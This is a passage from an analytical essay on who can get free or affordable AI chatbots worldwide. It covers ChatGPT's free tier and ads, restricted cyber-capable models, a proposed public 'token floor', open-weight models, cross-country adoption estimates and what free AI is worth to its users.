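Free users can also search the web, analyse data, upload files and create images, but OpenAI limits most of these, and people who reach a limit must wait or pay. Bonifacic (2026) noted in *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* that voice also stayed limited. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* also lists small free allowances of in-depth research and of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

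The change is most helpful to people who read and write easily. Someone who can't read needs the assistant to listen and speak, and someone with a confusing letter from the tax office may need to photograph it. OpenAI still limits the use of both voice and images, presumably because they cost more to provide.

Free users don't get agents that work on their own, either. OpenAI's agents, called dots, can watch for apartments within a budget or look for a better deal when an internet bill rises. Until December 2026, personal accounts needed the Pro plan, which costs $100 a month or more, to have a dot, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. OpenAI then opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot detects that the price of a television has fallen $300 since its owner bought it, and requests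 a refund once the owner agrees. That refund would cover 15 months of Plus, but a household must first be able to pay the $20 monthly fee.

The price of a dot fell by 80% in about two months, so free users may not have to wait long for one. But an agent that keeps working between conversations also keeps using computing power, which makes it harder to give away than a chat.

### Models for selected organisations

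Some models aren't for sale to the public. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at hacking, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, although the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic has also released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

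OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra, which it classed as "Critical" for cybersecurity, to a limited set of organisations first and planned to open it to paying subscribers within days, 9to5Mac reported. The plan didn't include free users. OpenAI also requires special approval for GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. It offers approved laboratories at American universities up to 30 accounts free for a year, but they need separate approval to use Rosalind.

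People who never used Mythos may have benefited from the restriction, if the chosen organisations repaired software that everyone depends on. Wider access would also have helped criminals. In cases like this, giving everyone access can conflict with benefiting everyone, and a company that counts only its users would wrongly choose wider access.

The most capable models may be ones that only their makers use. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that, while testing unreleased models, each company found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods.

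### What free users pay instead of money

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults logged in to the Free and Go plans. The company's stated reason in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) is that ads help pay for the computing behind free access. It planned pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand that spring, and by August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

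At first, OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and ad interactions. It has since described a second-price auction weighted by relevance, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). In such an auction, the winner pays roughly what it takes to beat the runner-up, and an ad that suits the conversation well can win with a lower bid. Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that, by October, a language model was working out what the user wanted across several messages before the auction took place.

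Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a narrower system that chooses ads using the current question, the user's rough location and their device, but not yet their earlier chats. The rules may vary between countries.

OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks. It doesn't show ads to people who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are. In February, it also kept ads out of conversations about health and politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August it was accepting some health and finance ads and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. It may still keep ads out of conversations about illness. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that in October it was testing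 ads that appear while ChatGPT is processing a request.

Free users could turn ads off from the start, in exchange for fewer free messages a day. OpenAI announced those terms when it still limited text chats and hasn't updated them in that announcement since lifting the limit, so it is unclear what users now give up by turning ads off.

OpenAI may also use free users' conversations to improve its models unless they opt out, and the same applies on the $8 plan. Opting out is free, but users have to know that they can.

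Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examined who sees ads on ChatGPT. They discussed their study in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, an October article for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. With Ro Encarnación, they created 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial mixes. They ran more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the study in more detail.

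Simulated accounts from poorer neighbourhoods saw more ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, which compounds to about 64% over a difference of $50,000. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, though their sample was too small to rule one out. They couldn't tell why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, or the accounts may have had different kinds of conversation.

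The study suggests that some people see more ads than others, even on the same plans, but it doesn't show that OpenAI targets poor people. Users saw few ads, roughly one for every 35 conversations. Someone who had ten conversations a day would have seen about two ads a week, although OpenAI has since expanded its advertising.

Advertising is less suited to funding access in poor countries. Donner suggests in *Is Compute the New Airtime?* that it may work best with people who have enough money to interest advertisers but not enough to avoid ads by subscribing. A farmer in Malawi with $50 a month has too little to do either. OpenAI can use money it earns elsewhere to keep serving her, but her free account then depends on the company's goodwill or its hopes for future growth.

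### Gemini, Claude and Meta AI

OpenAI's rivals pay for free access differently. *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?* (Rumage, 2026) reports that Google had no plans in February 2026 to put ads in its Gemini app, although it showed them in its AI search tools. Anthropic said it would keep ads out of Claude. Google can pay for Gemini out of its search advertising, while Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and gets little from free users except the chance that they will subscribe or recommend Claude at work. In 2025, both companies gave free users a limited number of messages, mostly with models below their best.

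Meta puts its assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, so people who already use those apps don't need to find or install anything. Donner lists this among six ways of paying for AI, and notes that the platform absorbs the cost or recovers it some other way. In most countries, Meta has used people's conversations with the assistant since December 2025 to help choose the ads and posts they see.

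Meta's approach may reach the poorest users best. Many mobile operators sell cheap data bundles for WhatsApp alone, and people who can afford nothing more can use Meta's assistant but perhaps no other. India's telecoms regulator raised a similar concern about Free Basics, worrying that some people would know only the parts of the internet a company had selected.

### Who can't open an account

The UN's International Telecommunication Union estimated in *Facts and Figures 2025* that 6 billion people were online and 2.2 billion weren't. About 1.3 billion of those online live in mainland China, Russia and Iran, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. That leaves about 4.7 billion people, or 57% of the world. OpenAI also requires users to be at least 13, which lowers the share to perhaps half.

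This count is rough because some people in unsupported countries get in by disguising their location. It is also somewhat unfair to OpenAI, since the Chinese government blocks ChatGPT and OpenAI couldn't reach most people there even if it wanted to. China also has capable free chatbots of its own, so people there aren't missing out on free AI. But OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, and its free product doesn't show that it has benefited people who have no access to it.

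Most people who are offline live within reach of a mobile signal. They are more likely to lack a suitable phone, money for data, or the ability to read what appears on the screen. The World Bank and its partners estimated that 666 million people had no electricity at home in 2023. Many of them own phones but have to pay someone to charge them. Because accounts are already free, an AI company can't remove most of these barriers by cutting its price.

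Even people who are online may not be able to use a chatbot freely. Donner found in earlier research that people with prepaid phones "dip and sip", using the internet in short bursts while they watch their balance. Unlimited chats are worth less to them because each one uses data. He expects many people to ration AI in the same way.

Children under 13 are a different case, since few parents would want a company to count them as potential customers. Teenagers can have a free account with a parent's permission, and these accounts should carry no ads. OpenAI restricted dots to adults at launch.

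### The $20 plan in three countries

For people who can open an account, the next barrier is the price of a better one. According to the World Bank, national income per person in 2024 was very roughly $84,000 in the United States, $2,700 in India and $600 in Malawi. A $20 monthly subscription costs about 0.3% of average income in the United States, 9% in India and 40% in Malawi. Most people earn less than the average, so the typical share is higher in all three countries.

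OpenAI charges less in some places. It first tested the Go plan in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month (Willison, 2026), which is about $4.50, or 2% of the average income there. But Go comes with the same model as the free plan. Subscribers also need a way to pay, and many people have no bank card. OpenAI has been adding local payment methods, such as the Vietnamese mobile wallet MoMo in October 2026.

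The plan that comes with OpenAI's best public model is a minor expense in rich countries but unaffordable for most people in poor ones. The first premise is true of about half the world if "the product" means the free chatbot, and of far fewer people if it means OpenAI's best public model.

### The token divide

Some American writers worry that this gap will widen inequality even within rich countries. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, calls it a "token divide" and argues in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone won't close it. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) adds that people who use frontier models also have hundreds of hours of practice, and that most people don't know what to do with such models even where they are free.

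In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, Frazier (2026) develops the argument through disputes between landlords and tenants. Landlords usually hire lawyers and tenants usually don't, so landlords win. AI could help tenants catch up. Frazier cites the Stanford professor Julian Nyarko, who found that, on complex legal questions, law professors preferred AI's answers to those of fellow professors 75% of the time. But if landlords' lawyers have strong AI and tenants have weak AI or none, the gap could grow.

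Frazier's main example is Maria, an imaginary restaurant owner in Texas. Her landlord, her insurer and her largest competitor all use AI against her interests, while she has a free chatbot that cuts her off after five exchanges. That limit was already out of date for ChatGPT when Frazier published the example, three weeks after OpenAI announced that it would remove its limit on text chats. Maria could now ask as many questions as she liked, but she would still lack an agent to search through years of leases and insurance letters or to keep working on her claim overnight.

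Businesses can outspend her. Roytburg reported that the 1% of companies on Ramp that use AI most intensively spend about $7,200 per employee each month. That would buy 360 Plus subscriptions, but much of it presumably goes toward writing software, and a restaurant owner wouldn't need to spend nearly that much.

A gap like this matters most when people compete. If Maria asks how to treat a burn, someone else's better model doesn't make her answer worse. But in a dispute with her landlord, she could fall further behind even as her model improves, if his improves faster. Wheeler's claim that cheaper AI won't be enough is therefore strongest for contests, such as lawsuits, job applications and business competition, and weakest for advice and learning.

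### Frazier's token floor

Frazier wants Congress to guarantee every American a minimum level of access to AI. Congress would set up an AI Access Fund, and the Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified companies. Each person would get a monthly allowance to spend on any certified model, for legal help, business planning or anything else. The money could come from a charge on the revenue of large frontier AI companies, or from the Universal Service Fund, through which telecoms companies subsidise phone and broadband access.

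Letting people choose the provider is central to the plan. Altman has proposed giving every citizen a slice of computing power on a future OpenAI model, but Frazier objects that this would give a single company too much control. He also rejects Zuckerberg's proposed auction system because it doesn't guarantee anyone anything.

Frazier doesn't say how large the allowance should be, though its cost and usefulness depend on that. Giving about 340 million Americans $5 a month would cost around $20 billion a year, more than twice what the Universal Service Fund usually spends. At developer prices, $5 buys 50 million input tokens from GPT-6 Luna but only 625,000 from GPT-6.2 Astra, and fewer output tokens from either. People who already have unlimited chats with Luna would gain little from more Luna tokens, so the allowance would be useful mainly for buying small amounts of access to a better model.

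The plan would also cover only people in the United States. It would give Maria more than she has now, but nothing to people in countries whose governments can't afford such a fund and have no frontier AI companies to charge.

### Cheaper tokens and open-weight models

Falling prices may solve part of the problem without a fund. In the Ramp data, the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell by about 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to 68 cents, although Frazier wrote in August that AI companies were raising the cost of tokens. Some of the drop came from price cuts, such as OpenAI's 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna, but some came from customers switching to weaker models, so the average overstates how much the prices of individual models fell.

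Cheaper tokens don't necessarily narrow the gap in AI use between rich users and everyone else. Fortune (2026) discusses the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it gets cheaper that they spend more on it in total. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. If rich users respond to lower prices by running more agents, the gap can grow even as everyone gets more AI.

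Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, offer free access that doesn't depend on a company's free tier. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on benchmark scores. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. On those figures, the benchmark performance the public can buy today should be free to download within months.

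Open-weight models are free to download but cost money to run. The best ones are far too large for a phone or an ordinary laptop, and Donner says that running one's own model demands a lot of hardware and skill. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp use open-source or Chinese models. Open-weight models also aren't always the cheapest to use. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that GPT-5.6 Luna was now cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

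Most people who benefit from open-weight models will probably use them on computers that someone else runs. A health ministry could run a model that serves every clinic in the country, in the local language and without ads, and no company could later move it to a paid plan. The ministry would still need chips, electricity and engineers, which are scarcest in the countries where a $20 subscription costs the most relative to income.

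## Who uses AI around the world

Most people who can use ChatGPT don't use it weekly, which contradicts premise 2 of the argument from free access, that people who can get the product use it. In late 2026, roughly 4.1 billion people, about half the world's population, could open an account. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, or about three in ten of those eligible. The share would be higher for monthly use, and some of the others use Gemini or another rival. But ChatGPT would need more than 800 million additional weekly users to reach even half of those eligible.

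To show where AI users live, researchers estimate each country's adoption rate, the share of its population that used an AI product in a given period. They use household surveys and data on computers, accounts and web traffic, and their estimates can differ by a factor of two.

### Microsoft's estimates

The most complete figures come from Microsoft and cover 147 economies. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Microsoft takes data from Windows computers whose owners let it collect usage data, and calculates the share of reasonably active users who visited any of 19 AI products. It multiplies this share by an estimate of how many people aged 15 to 64 have a computer or tablet. It then scales the result up to account for phones, using each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic.

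In a country where half of people have a computer and 40% of Windows users visit an AI site, Misra and colleagues would estimate that 20% of people use AI on a computer. If phones carried as much web traffic as computers, they would put phone use at 20% too. Because some people use AI on both, they would then subtract an overlap of 4% (20% of 20%), for a total of 36%. That overlap would be right if using AI on a phone were unrelated to using it on a computer. But the same people tend to do both, which makes the estimate too high. If everyone who used AI on one device also used it on the other, the true rate would be 20%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge this bias but expect it to be slight.

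The estimates are weakest for the poorest countries, where few people own a computer. The formula uses a minimum of 10% for computer access, because the researchers thought the results would otherwise be unrealistically low. They also give many countries a regional average. Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, has the same rate in the 2025 data as Ghana, Mali and Niger, 8.71%. In rich countries, the problem is that some people use privacy settings to refuse to share data. Where unusually many do, as in parts of Europe, the researchers blend the country's own figure with the global average.

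Microsoft's figures also leave out AI features built into other software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). The list of 19 products includes Meta's AI website but not the assistant inside WhatsApp, which may be the easiest one for poor people to reach. It also leaves out Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China.

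The researchers all work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, one of the 19 products, and owns a large stake in the company that makes another. Any bias could run in either direction, since Microsoft could benefit if the findings show impressive growth or a worrying gap that governments might pay it to close.

### Account data and web traffic

OpenAI and Anthropic can directly observe how people use their products. The largest study of ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues. Most of them worked for OpenAI, although Deming is a Harvard economist. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the study drew on 1.5 million conversations from consumer plans, which software sorted into categories so that no researcher had to read them. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time.

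Account data records real use, on phones as well as computers, but it counts accounts rather than people, so someone with two accounts counts twice and a family that shares one counts once. OpenAI estimates users' locations from their internet addresses, and says the estimates may be wrong for people on mobile networks or using software that disguises their location. It infers gender from first names. It has no data on countries it doesn't serve, including China.

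Anthropic publishes a similar series on Claude, the Anthropic Economic Index. Its September 2025 edition divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means a country uses Claude as much as its working-age population would predict. Singapore scored about 4.6 and India 0.27, a ratio of 17 to 1. Microsoft's ratio between the two countries for the first half of 2025 was about 4 to 1. Anthropic measures the amount of use and Microsoft the number of users, so part of the difference may be that Singaporeans use AI more intensively. But Claude is also less popular and appeals to programmers, and its use may be unusually concentrated in rich countries.

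The World Bank, which does not sell AI products, made the first broad attempt to map AI use. Its paper *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu and Wang, 2024) used purchased estimates of traffic to the 40 most popular AI websites. In March 2024, middle-income countries accounted for more than half of that traffic and low-income countries for less than 1%. Web traffic is a poor guide to the number of users, because a few enthusiasts can generate a lot of visits. As Misra and colleagues point out, the World Bank's ranking of visits per internet user put Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top.

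### Household surveys

Surveys collect answers directly from people, so they can cover every AI product and record each person's age, schooling and income. But people may misremember or not realise that a tool they use contains AI. Good surveys are also scarce in poorer countries, where uncertainty about AI use is greatest.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asked about generative AI in its 2025 household survey. In the United States, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming have run a regular survey since 2024. Their results are quite different from Microsoft's.

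| Country | Microsoft, second half of 2025 | Household survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 29% | 48% (Eurostat) |
| Italy | 28% | 20% (Eurostat) |
| United States | 28% | 55% (Bick, Blandin and Deming) |

Microsoft reports that Danes and Italians use AI at almost the same rate, while Eurostat found that Danes were more than twice as likely to use it. Blending Microsoft's figures with the global average makes countries look more alike than they are, which may explain some of the difference.

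The gap for China is larger still. Misra and colleagues estimated that China had a little over 195 million AI users in mid-2025. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet use, reported 515 million at about the same time. Its definition of a user is probably broader, but that alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a difference of more than 300 million people.

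Microsoft's worldwide total also looks low. Its rate for the second quarter of 2026, 18.8%, comes to about 1 billion people aged 15 to 64. ChatGPT alone passed a billion active users that July, and Gemini and the Chinese chatbots have hundreds of millions more. Even allowing for duplicate accounts and users outside that age range, Microsoft is probably undercounting. Its figures are more useful for comparing countries and tracking changes than for measuring the level of use, though even comparisons between individual countries aren't very reliable.

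### The gap between the Global North and the Global South

Microsoft divides the world into a Global North of richer countries and a Global South of poorer ones. The Global South has about 80% of the world's working-age people, so it must include China. The table gives adoption rates from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and rates for a more recent quarter from a report by the Thai news service InfoQuest, published on the website RYT9 (2026). The ratios and the last column are calculated from those rates.

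| Period | North | South | Gap in points | Ratio | Users living in the South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 | 69% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 | 69% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 | 69% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 | 68% |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South grew by almost 3 percentage points in about a year, but the ratio barely changed. Working-age people in the North were about 1.75 times as likely to use AI as those in the South at both the start and the end of that period.

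Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reported that adoption in the North "grew nearly twice as fast" as in the South in the second half of 2025. This is true in percentage points, with a rise of 1.8 in the North and 1.0 in the South. But the North started higher, and it would be equally accurate to say that adoption grew by about 8% in both. In the first quarter of 2026, the North grew faster by both measures, with relative growth of 11% compared with 9% in the South. In the second quarter, both grew by about 5%, and the gap in percentage points widened again.

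The gap in percentage points measures how many more people out of every hundred use AI in the North than in the South. The ratio is better for judging whether the South is catching up, because two groups that grow at the same percentage rate from different starting points will always move further apart in percentage points.

The last column comes from treating the world rate as an average of the North and South rates, weighted by population. In the first quarter of 2026, the rate was 17.8% worldwide, 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South. For the average to be 17.8%, about 80% of the world's working-age people must live in the South. Since 15.4% of them use AI, users in the South make up 12.3% of the world's working-age population, which is 69% of the 17.8% who use AI worldwide.

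By the same method, about two-thirds of the people who took up AI between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 live in the South. A company could therefore truthfully say that most AI users, and most new users, are in poorer countries, even though the gap is widening. Most users are there mainly because most people are. If people everywhere were equally likely to use AI, 80% of users would be in the South.

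A widening percentage-point gap in AI use can be temporary. If two countries follow the same path from no users to 80% of the population, with one five years behind the other, the gap between them widens while the leader is growing fastest and narrows once the leader begins to run out of new users. Mobile phones spread in roughly this way. The data so far don't show whether AI will do the same or whether use in the Global South will level off at a lower rate.

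### Four times faster in the poorest countries

OpenAI reported that by May 2025, ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. This is compatible with the widening gap that Microsoft reported.

If AI use rises from 1% to 3% of people in a poor country and from 30% to 45% in a rich one, it has grown four times as fast in the poor country (200% versus 50%), but the gap between the two has widened from 29 to 42 percentage points. Growing four times as fast narrows the gap in points only if the rich country's starting rate was less than four times the poor country's.

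The real gap between high-income and low-income countries was much larger than that. In a 2025 update to its web-traffic study, the World Bank estimated that about a quarter of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with under 1% in low-income countries. Starting that low, usage in the poorest countries could grow four times as fast for some time and still fall further behind in percentage points. The poor country in the example does gain in relative terms, from a thirtieth of the rich country's rate to a fifteenth.

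OpenAI's later publications also emphasise relative growth. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* charts each region's weekly users relative to that region's own level in July 2023, and the lines for Africa and Asia are the steepest. A region that grew from 1 million users to 20 million would have a line twice as steep as one that grew from 50 million to 500 million, even though it added only 19 million users and the larger region added 450 million.

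OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* makes the stronger claim that, in the second quarter of 2026, countries with low use per person were "gradually catching up" with the early adopters. That could be true of ChatGPT even if Microsoft is right about AI as a whole, because people in the leading countries have more rival products to switch to. OpenAI's data also leaves out China, while Microsoft's includes it. OpenAI's country map can't settle the question because it ranks countries by messages per person, and a country can rise in the ranking even as the gap between it and the leaders grows.

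### Income, connections and language

People in richer countries tend to use AI more. Misra and colleagues ranked countries by income per person and by AI use, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The Economic Index found a similar pattern for Claude, with use per person about 0.7% higher where national income per person was 1% higher. At that rate, a country twice as rich as another would use Claude about 60% more per person.

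There are large exceptions. In the first half of 2025, Jordan's rate was 25%, almost level with the United States and well above Japan's 17%, although Japan's income per person was more than seven times Jordan's. The United States makes most of the leading models but ranked only 21st in the second quarter of 2026, with 33% of working-age people using AI, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United Arab Emirates ranked first, with 73%.

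Some of the effect of income comes from internet access. Microsoft estimates that 90% of people in the North and 66% in the South are online. Dividing the adoption rates for early 2026 by those figures implies that about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South use AI. If the South were as well connected as the North, and its newly connected people used AI as much as those already online, its adoption rate would rise from 15% to 21%, closing nearly half of the gap.

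In the 15 least connected countries for which Misra and colleagues have separate estimates, an average of 23% of internet users used AI, compared with 20% in the other countries. They conclude that the main barrier in the least connected countries is access rather than lack of demand.

This is plausible but overstated. The people in a poor country who already have the internet are mostly its richer, younger and better educated residents, and the researchers accept that later arrivals may take up AI more slowly. The calculation can also go badly wrong. Malawi's adoption rate of 9% is a regional average shared with Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique. Because few Malawians are online, dividing that rate by the share who are implies that 46% of Malawi's internet users use AI, a higher share than in Norway. The World Bank's estimate for ChatGPT in low-income countries was under 1%. The true figure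 is presumably somewhere in between, but nobody has the survey data to determine it.

Using AI takes basic digital skills as well as an internet connection. Microsoft estimates that 48% of people in the Global South have those skills, compared with 70% in the Global North. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also identifies weak management and institutions as obstacles, and recommends that poorer countries adapt cheap AI to particular tasks and local languages.

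Language also seems to affect how many people use AI. In a separate 2025 paper, Microsoft researchers estimated that countries whose main languages have little text online had about 20% fewer AI users than their income and other circumstances would predict. Microsoft also credits AI models' improved Korean for some of South Korea's growth in AI use, from 26% of working-age people in the first half of 2025 to 41% a year later. But the Korean government was promoting AI over the same period, and there was a craze for cartoon-style pictures made with ChatGPT, so it is hard to tell how much language contributed.

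The Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot in January 2025. Over the following months, the share of working-age people in China who used AI rose from 8% to 20% in Microsoft's data. Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's success largely to its price, but ChatGPT already had a free version. DeepSeek's market share was largest in China, Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where people have trouble getting American products. For them, having access to a good chatbot probably mattered more than getting it for free. Price may have mattered more in Africa and elsewhere in Asia, where the free version of ChatGPT had tighter limits than DeepSeek at the time.

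### Light and heavy users

An adoption rate counts someone who asked one question in three months the same as someone who works with AI all day. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* compares the typical subscriber to ChatGPT's $20 Plus plan with one at the 95th percentile of use. The heavier user consumed seven times as much "thinking", the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. Both paid for the same plan, so the gap came from how they used it.

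Usage is probably even more unequal among free users, since many of them hardly use ChatGPT, but OpenAI's comparison doesn't cover them. Ramp's spending data showed that heavy use is more concentrated still among businesses.

OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* reports that some countries use three times as much thinking per person as others, and that income alone doesn't explain the difference. India ranks in the top five. But *OpenAI ranks India among top AI markets globally, highlights adoption gap*, a report in an Indian telecoms magazine, explains that this ranking is based on Plus subscribers. Most Indians can't afford Plus, so its subscribers are likely to be programmers, business owners and other people with a strong reason to pay. The ranking therefore shows that India has some very advanced users, but it provides very little information about how Indians in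 general use AI.

The same article reports that India's ten largest cities have about half of its AI users but less than 10% of its population. People there are at least nine times as likely to use AI as people in the rest of the country. This gap is much larger than the one between the Global North and the Global South, and it does not show up in India's national average.

heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI treats more thinking as a sign of more productivity, and that OpenAI itself would gain most from heavier use. The objection is fair. A model can think for a long time about a question that didn't matter, or give a short answer that saves someone a day's work. The amount of thinking is a reasonable measure of how much computing power people get from AI, but it is a poor measure of what they get out of it.

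### Work and personal use

Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of consumer ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from about half in mid-2024 to nearly three-quarters a year later, because personal use grew faster than work use. In roughly three-quarters of conversations, users wanted practical guidance, information or help with writing. Users sought information or advice in half of all messages and asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%. The rest were mostly personal reflection and play.

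These figures cover consumer plans only. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes that leaving out its business, education and coding products understates total use at work. But consumer plans are the right ones to examine when judging free access, and their figures suggest that people mostly use free AI as an adviser in daily life.

Work use is more common among people who already have good jobs. In the same study, Chatterji and colleagues matched some users to public information about their education and occupation, without seeing individual records. Work accounted for 46% of messages from users with a bachelor's degree and 37% from those without one. The share was highest, at 57%, among people in computer-related jobs. If AI raises pay mainly through use at work, two groups with equal numbers of users could have quite unequal gains in income.

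People in different countries also use AI for different purposes. In the September 2025 index, programming made up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. This doesn't mean that Indians in general are keener programmers, because when few people in a country use a product, they are often specialists, and everyday uses become more common as the wider public adopts it.

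### Gender, age, education and earnings

About 80% of ChatGPT's weekly users had typically male first names in early 2023, but by mid-2025 slightly more than half had typically female ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says more women than men now use ChatGPT*. OpenAI presents this as evidence that its product has spread to the general population, and as far as gender goes, it is good evidence. Names are an imperfect guide to gender, but misclassified names are unlikely to explain a change that large.

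A worldwide balance between men and women can hide gaps within countries. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* found that Indian women used ChatGPT less than Indian men, although the gap was beginning to narrow. Since India is one of ChatGPT's largest markets, women must outnumber men by more than the worldwide average in some other countries.

*Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt, Cranney and Koning, 2024) combined 18 studies of more than 140,000 people and found that women used AI less than men in nearly every region and occupation. The gap remained even in a study that gave men and women the same opportunity to use ChatGPT, which suggests that equal access doesn't by itself lead to equal use. Most of the data predates the change in ChatGPT's users, so the gap may have shrunk since.

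Age makes a bigger difference. Chatterji and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. In a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 58% of Americans under 30 had used ChatGPT, but only 10% of those aged 65 and over had. OpenAI reported that growth in early 2026 was spread more widely across age groups, so older people may be starting to catch up. Pew also found a large gap by education, even though ChatGPT was free in the United States and most people there were online. About half of American graduates had tried it, compared with 18% of people who hadn't studied beyond high school.

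There is less evidence about income within countries. The best comes from Denmark. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked official records to a large survey of workers in 11 occupations in which ChatGPT could be useful, such as teaching, journalism and software development. Those who used ChatGPT had earned slightly more before it came out, even though they tended to have less experience. Women were 16 percentage points less likely to have used it for work than men in the same occupation. Many workers said they needed training or that their employer restricted its use. Telling some workers how much time ChatGPT could save made no lasting difference to whether they used it.

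### What a count of users leaves out

People can use AI without gaining from it. A user may ask a chatbot for a recipe they would have found just as quickly with a web search, or follow its bad advice about a tax return. Adoption rates also rise when companies add AI to products people already have, whether or not they wanted it. Regular use is better evidence of benefit, since most people stop using things that don't help them. But people also keep habits they would rather not have, and some use AI only because their employer insists.

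A count of users also leaves out people who gain from someone else's use of AI, such as patients whose clinic uses it or shoppers who pay less because a manufacturer used it to cut waste. These indirect gains could be larger than the direct ones, particularly for young children and for people who can't read or have no phone.

Adoption rates don't measure how many people benefit from AI. Suppose two villages have 100 adults each. In one, a single health worker uses AI to improve the care of everyone who lives there, and the adoption rate is 1%. In the other, the rate is 30% because 30 people try a chatbot, but they give up when it doesn't understand their language well.

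## What free AI is worth to the people who use it

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues found in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026) that about half of American AI users would give up every chatbot for a month for around $11, while roughly one in eight would refuse $500. Their survey is the most direct evidence so far on premise 3 of the argument from free access, that using the product leaves people better off. It suggests that most users gain something but a small group gets most of the value.

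Economists disagree about how much ordinary people get out of AI. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) quotes the economist Paul Krugman as writing that "hardly any of the benefits" trickle down to regular Americans, and replies that Krugman basically ignores what consumers gain. This dispute is hard to settle for free products because nobody pays a price that would show what they are worth.

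### What GDP leaves out

Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. If a chatbot is worth $50 a month to someone who pays $20, her surplus is $30. If she gets it for free, her surplus is the full $50.

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts goods and services at their prices, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to it directly and can even lower it. If a family asks a chatbot about its tax forms instead of buying a $40 guide, consumer spending falls by $40, even if the chatbot gives better advice.

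In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI has had little effect on American productivity growth so far, although consumers and firms are adopting it quickly. The gains from using AI at home could still be large or small, because productivity statistics mostly cover what people produce for sale.

Economists measure the gains directly by using willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up something they already have. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) explored doing this for digital products with very large online surveys in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*. The method also works for paid products, because a subscriber who gives up a $20 plan saves the $20, so the smallest extra payment she would accept is her surplus.

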